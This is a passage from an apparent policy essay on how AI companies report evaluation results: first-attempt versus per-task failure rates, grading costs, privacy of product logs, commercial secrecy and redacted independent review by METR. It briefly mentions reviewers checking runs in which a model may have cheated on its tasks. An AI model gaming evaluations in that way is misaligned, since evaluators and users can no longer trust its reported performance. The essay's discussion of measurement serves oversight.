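Companies should generally report the failure rate on first attempts to describe the model, and the failure rate per task to describe what users get. They should print the counts next to the percentages so that readers can calculate other rates.

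### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Good measurement can be expensive. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day, and repeating such long jobs multiplies the cost. The international network's guide says evaluators have to balance the number of trials against their budget, but it doesn't say which steps a poorly funded team should prioritise.

However, repeated runs don't always take up most of the time. METR estimates that about 1,000 runs should take roughly a day, but a full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because METR's software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated.

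A team can fill in most of the one-page report by running the tasks once and saving every output. Only pass^3 requires separate repeated runs. Grading costs more than running the tasks. At ten minutes per output, grading all 1,281 would take experts about 214 hours. Grading 200 random first attempts would take about 33 hours and estimate the success rate to within 6 percentage points. A team with little money should start with those 200, then grade some of the answers that users accepted, and add repeated runs only if consistency matters for its product.

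The privacy objection is stronger for live products than for tests. Full benchmark logs contain the evaluator's own questions, but a product's logs contain private messages, and users may assume that a discarded answer is gone. Asking users for permission helps, but those who agree may differ from the rest. A reasonable compromise is to grade a small random sample under strict access rules, delete the text after a fixed period, and keep only the grades, attempt numbers and kinds of error. The published report needs only totals, and companies should leave out or combine groups so small that a reader could identify someone.

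Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. If one company reports a 22% first-attempt failure rate and its rival reports only that 7.5% of tasks remain unresolved, the more honest company may lose customers even if the products are equally good. Disclosing the number of attempts and the selection rule can reveal how much computing a product uses.

Outside review can help with the second problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to non-public information and kept the right to redact it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, tell readers whether they depended on redacted evidence, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers have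 to trust METR's judgement about the redacted evidence, but they know which conclusions depend on it. An evaluator could check a company's retry figures in the same way without publishing the company's selection method.

Companies already publish some sensitive figures when they want to. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much its own staff use agents and how that use compares with the cost of human labour. The totals in the one-page report would reveal less about how a product works than such figures do.

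The competitive disadvantage is harder to remove while disclosure is voluntary. Large buyers could reduce it by requiring the same report from every bidder. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to support AI evaluation during procurement by the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies. Those evaluations would be a good place to ask for first-attempt results and hidden failures alongside the final success rate.
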